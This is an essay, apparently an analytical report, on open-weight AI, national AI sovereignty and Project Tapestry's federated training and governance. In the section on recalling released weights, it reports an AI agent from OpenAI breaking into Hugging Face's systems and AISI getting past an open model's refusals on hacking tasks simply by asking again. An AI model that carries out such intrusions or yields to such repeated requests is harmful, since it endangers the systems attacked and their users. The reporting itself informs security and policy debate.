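Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, starts from this problem in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from mid-2026. He shares Annunziata's worry that a handful of companies will decide who may work on advanced AI, and calls the result a "permissioned frontier". But he says that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the answer is not "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons, an institution where scientists from many universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing power, strong models and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay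 for it.

Konwinski accepts that the commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to methods that richer laboratories overlook, and that scientists could do important work without joining a closed company. He compares this to the early internet, whose designers kept its protocols open.

The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that each new generation of frontier models costs billions again, whereas anyone can copy a protocol for almost nothing. Konwinski gives no budget and does not explain who would choose the projects that get the computers, though making that choice would itself be a form of power. Still, his proposal addresses the cost of building new models, which free weights cannot. It is close to the National AI Research Resource that the AI Alliance asked the US government to make permanent.

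### The objection that nobody can recall released weights

Open models are available to criminals as well as to hospitals. A developer can monitor a closed model's users, ban some of them and improve its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in a July 2026 company statement that this is very difficult with open models, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He is most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

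Good evidence supports the technical part of this claim. AISI tested the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro and got past its occasional refusals to help with hacking tasks just by asking a few more times. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that another Chinese open model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

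Amodei agrees that open models strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control. He does not want to ban them, but he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include IBM and Meta, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. But it argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model. Annunziata's podcast colleague Sarah Amos, of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, made a similar point in 2025, consistent with the conclusion about safety in Annunziata's 2024 slides.

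Their best example came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that software carried out from start to finish, and OpenAI's agents turned out to be responsible. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. The Stack reported that Hugging Face then used the open model GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

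The episode shows that a closed laboratory can cause serious harm and that its safeguards can get in a defender's way. It is weaker evidence on whether open models are safe. Closed laboratories could loosen their safeguards for approved defenders, but nobody can take an open model back from an attacker. Hugging Face also has unusually skilled staff. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, objects that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Inspection has a similar limit, because a developer who learns of a flaw can correct the next release but not the copies people already have.

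AISI treats the capability gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The gap also keeps prices up for firms deciding whether to leave their supplier. A narrower gap therefore gives customers more power over the laboratories but leaves defenders less time.

Amodei's tests would still involve some of this trade-off, even if regulators applied them equally to open and closed models. A laboratory whose closed model showed dangerous abilities might still be able to sell it with monitoring and restricted access. The developer of an equally capable open model could not offer those safeguards and might have to keep the weights private. Customers would then have no open alternative to the most capable models, for which laboratories can already charge the most.

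## Whether open development gives countries control of their AI

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Chow reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) that this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign-born employees. The government cited national security, and officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.

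Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access returned the next day.

The harm was probably small because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, only selected partners had Mythos 5, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But a foreign hospital or ministry that had built on either model would have lost it without any say in the decision and without knowing when access would return.

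An organisation running an open model on its own machines would have carried on as usual. In his 2025 interview, Annunziata suggested that Vietnam adapt models others had made, which would give it roughly this protection. In 2026 he no longer treated that as enough.

### From downloading models to helping build them

The AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026. In its announcement, Annunziata called it a way for the world to build the most capable AI together "without giving up sovereignty".

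On June 24, with the suspension still in force, Annunziata told a meeting at IBM's New York offices that AI developers were using only "a very small fraction of the world's resources, especially data". According to the AI Alliance, he added that developers of open-weight models typically hide the training data and the process behind them, so the models are not truly open. Earlier that month, also according to the AI Alliance, he had said that Tapestry should leave the value and control of AI with "those developing and deploying it".

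A year earlier, Annunziata had been relaxed about what "open" meant, and the AI Alliance's working definition still lets developers keep training data secret. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who advises the Alliance, makes a similar complaint on its *Project Tapestry* page: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

### How Project Tapestry works

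Annunziata wants countries to train a shared model without pooling their data. A laboratory normally trains a frontier model in one place, because its chips have to exchange results every step or every few steps over very fast connections. Sites on different continents can't do that, so Tapestry's engineers let each one train alone for long stretches. The AI Alliance (2026) describes a repeating cycle:

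1. A central coordinator sends the base model to every participating site.
2. Each site trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. The site sends back the changes in the model's weights, while the data stays at home.
4. The coordinator merges the changes into the base model.
5. The coordinator sends out the new base, and the sites start again.

A site can also train its own copy further and keep the result. The engineers call the design "N+1", for the N models that belong to the participants and the one they share. In his slides *Consortium Training* (2026), Dean Wampler, the IBM engineer who co-leads the architecture, compares it to the way phones learn to recognise faces. Millions of phones each train a model on their owner's face and send back only the updates. Tapestry would use dozens of large computing centres instead of phones.

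Merging is easiest to follow with a single weight. Suppose its value in the base model is 0.30. Training at site A moves it to 0.20, and training at site B moves it to 0.40. If A used three times as much data as B, the coordinator can give A's value three times the influence:

(3 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.40) ÷ 4 = 0.25

The coordinator repeats this for each of the model's weights, which may number in the billions. A plain average would have returned this weight to its starting value of 0.30, cancelling out the two sites' changes. The choice of formula therefore affects both how much the model learns and whose data it learns from.

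In New York, Wampler named unequal hardware and the merging method among the hard parts. He also warned that the model might memorise private data. A hospital's records could stay on its own computers and still leak if the trained model can reproduce them. Sending changes that have built up over many steps lowers this risk, because any one record has less effect on the total, but does not remove it.

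Taking data back would also be difficult. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes the engineers' plan to keep a history of contributions so that the coordinator can undo one. However, undoing a contribution in the shared base would not remove it from copies that other partners already have. Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, which is joining the project, prefers to keep such data out of the model. An AI system would query the owner's collection when it needed something and receive an answer instead of a copy. OpenMined is building a system like this for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. This approach gives the data's owner firmer control, but the model's users depend on the owner to keep answering.

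Tapestry also does not fully address Annunziata's complaint about hidden training data. If sites keep their data local, nobody, including the other sites, can inspect everything that shaped the base model. The Alliance wants partners to describe the origin, licence and quality of what they contribute. Outsiders would then learn more than they do from many developers of open-weight models, but they would have to trust the descriptions.

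### The first trial

Tapestry finished its first trial, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. The four sites were BharatGen (a publicly funded Indian AI developer), Monash University in Australia, and two others in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, and no training data left any site. When one site dropped off the network, the others kept training from the latest update they had. Other researchers had already trained models across separate data centres, but Tapestry did it across institutions that had no common employer, hardware or legal system.

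The Alliance also reported that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. Infrequent merging lets sites work independently over ordinary internet connections and makes private data harder to reconstruct. Unless the engineers find a better method, countries may have to give up some independence to get a better model.

Unequal hardware caused trouble too. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Both countries are large and have established research institutions, so the mismatch would probably be worse between India and a country with one modest computing centre.

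The most disappointing result was that further training on culturally grounded material changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A government that wants AI to suit its society cares mostly about that behaviour, since citizens will ask the model for advice and help with letters. In June the Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, and the September result is a good reason to ask how the Alliance measured it.

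The next stage, planned for September to November, was meant to include more sites, study the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and produce data rules that partners could sign. News in October was mostly about partners. On 5 October the AI Alliance announced its first technical milestones and wider collaborations with Vietnam and India. Two weeks later, India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026) reported that Australian researchers had joined the alliance, although Monash had already taken part in the trial.

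### How far Tapestry is from the frontier

The Alliance set itself a demanding test when it wrote, in its report on the May planning workshop in Paris, that "there is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance". It reasons that people will not use a national model if a foreign one is much better, so the country will still depend on the foreign model even if its government completely controls the national one.

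Tapestry is far from passing this test. Its roadmap calls for training a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and attempting frontier scale in summer 2027 or later, only if the project finds enough computing power, data and money. Until it can train its own base model, the project will start from another developer's open-weight model, according to the AI Alliance's technical site, *Project Tapestry*. For now, its partners inherit the hidden data and design decisions that Annunziata wants them to escape.

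In November, India's government unveiled Chariot-1, which a start-up had built from scratch under a separate national effort, the IndiaAI Mission. Its largest language model has 10.7 billion weights (Faisal, 2026, *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 280 times as many. The number of weights is a poor guide to quality, and a small model can run on a phone, but the difference suggests how much more computing power Tapestry would need to reach the frontier.

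When the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry, it was confident that the remaining work was mainly organisational. "The science is ready. What remains is coordination", it wrote on the launch page, *Project Tapestry* (2026). Annunziata said similarly in Paris that the central challenge was designing the collaboration rather than finding the capacity. But the obstacles named in his closing session were data, computing power, funding, and people and governance, most of which are shortages of capacity. Milestone Zero also left some of the science unsettled.

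The Alliance's best reason to think a consortium could catch up is data. Kaushik Bhatta, who works on its partnerships, told the New York meeting that about 5% of people speak English as their first language, while roughly half the text on the web is in English. Governments, factories and research institutes also hold records that they cannot or will not give to a foreign laboratory. A model trained on these could well be better at Vietnamese, or at running a Japanese production line. It is much less clear that it would also be better at mathematics or programming, and closed laboratories can buy specialist data too.

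Still, the Alliance's test is stricter than many countries need, since a government's routine work, like a company's, can run on a model some months behind the best. Countries may also be able to get close to the frontier more cheaply. Schwarz and colleagues argue in *Thomson Technical Report* that many kinds of institution can reach frontier performance by continuing to train existing open-weight models. This approach, which is close to what Annunziata recommended in 2025, costs far less than training a new base model, but it works only while someone keeps publishing good open-weight models.

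### Chips, cloud services and cost

A country with an excellent model of its own still needs chips, data centres and electricity to run it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats sovereignty as a separate choice at each of these layers. A state can control its software while depending on foreign suppliers for its hardware. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* describes only the United States and China as able to approach control of every layer, and other economies' dependence on them as deepening and largely involuntary.

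A shared model would not change who supplies a country's chips. The Alliance presents Vietnam as one of Tapestry's clearest national cases, but in December 2024 the Vietnamese government agreed with Nvidia to open an AI research centre, and Japan's plans for sovereign AI also rely on Nvidia deals, according to Chatham House.

In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a July 2026 study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues concluded that products sold as providing AI sovereignty also often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies behind them. Smaller suppliers have joined the market, but most build on foreign technology. The study's conclusion applies equally to IBM's sovereignty products.

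Different arrangements protect a country against different dangers:

| What happens | Country rents a closed model | Country runs a downloaded open model | Country takes part in Tapestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier cuts off access | It loses the model | It keeps its copy | It keeps its copy |
| The developer stops publishing new versions | It may still be able to rent them | Its model ages unless it finds another | It can keep training with the remaining partners, if they can pay |
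| The base model handles its language badly | It can complain or switch | It can adapt its copy | It can adapt its copy and contribute to the next base |
| It can't buy more chips | It can still rent | It can't easily expand | It can't easily expand or do its share of the training |

The last row is a problem for supporters of sovereignty, because a country that runs its own AI needs more hardware than one that rents and is therefore more exposed to a shortage. Its existing chips would keep working, though, so it would have more time to respond than it would to an order that takes effect the same evening.

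Cost is the other objection. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* accepts that countries have sound reasons to want control, including national security and better support for their languages. But it cautions that domestic systems may be too complex or expensive, and may be less capable, resilient or secure than foreign ones. CSET adds that a country behind the frontier may gain more by adopting AI quickly than by building its own. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns governments against using sovereignty as an excuse to avoid the best systems. It suggests that they become indispensable in one part of the AI industry, such as specialised models or energy, to gain some leverage over the rest.

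These objections apply most strongly to a country that tries to build everything alone. Tapestry would spread the cost, and Meinhardt and colleagues themselves recommend open-source AI because it gives a government more choices without cutting it off from frontier technology. They consider complete independence the wrong goal. On that view, how quickly a ministry could replace a lost part of its system matters more than whether every part is domestic. An open model on the ministry's own servers does well by that measure, even if the servers contain American chips.

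### Who would control Tapestry

Tapestry also has a central coordinator, which looks after the shared base and decides which contributions go into it. Christopher Nguyen, the chief architect, wants the design to prevent what he calls capture, in which participants have things "yanked" from them because somebody changed their business model. Meta's recent history shows why he worries about that. The design protects what a participant already has, since a country that leaves takes its own model with it, but it gives less protection to a country's influence over the next shared base.

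The Alliance plans to put Tapestry under a board of representatives from the major contributors. Who gets a seat will depend on what makes a contributor "major". If computing power counts most, the board will favour rich countries and large companies, while a small country with a valuable collection of texts in its own language may get no seat.

The same issue arises in merging. A small prototype, the AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, rejects contributions below a minimum quality and caps each participant's influence. In the example above, a 60% cap would reduce site A's influence from 75% and move the merged weight from 0.25 to 0.28, closer to site B's value. Someone has to choose that cap and judge what counts as quality. The AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* still lists as open questions how to weight contributions without letting anyone capture the process,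 and who decides how often sites contribute.

IBM employees have prominent roles in Tapestry. Annunziata chairs the Alliance, which will host the project, Wampler helps design the architecture, and the head of the Alliance in Europe organised the Paris workshop. In November IBM, BharatGen and the Indian company NxtGen published a reference design for sovereign AI systems, a market in which IBM has products to sell. None of this is evidence that IBM is steering Tapestry towards its own products, and the project needs engineers. But governments would have more reason to trust Tapestry if the Alliance published voting rules and kept suppliers from deciding matters that affect their own sales.

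American law may be a bigger risk than IBM. The Alliance's research body is an American non-profit and has to obey US export controls. An order like the one in June could in principle stop it from sending the next base model abroad. Partners in India and Vietnam would keep the copies they already had. Because Tapestry's software is open source, they could also set up another coordinator outside the United States if they had agreed on one beforehand and could pay for it.
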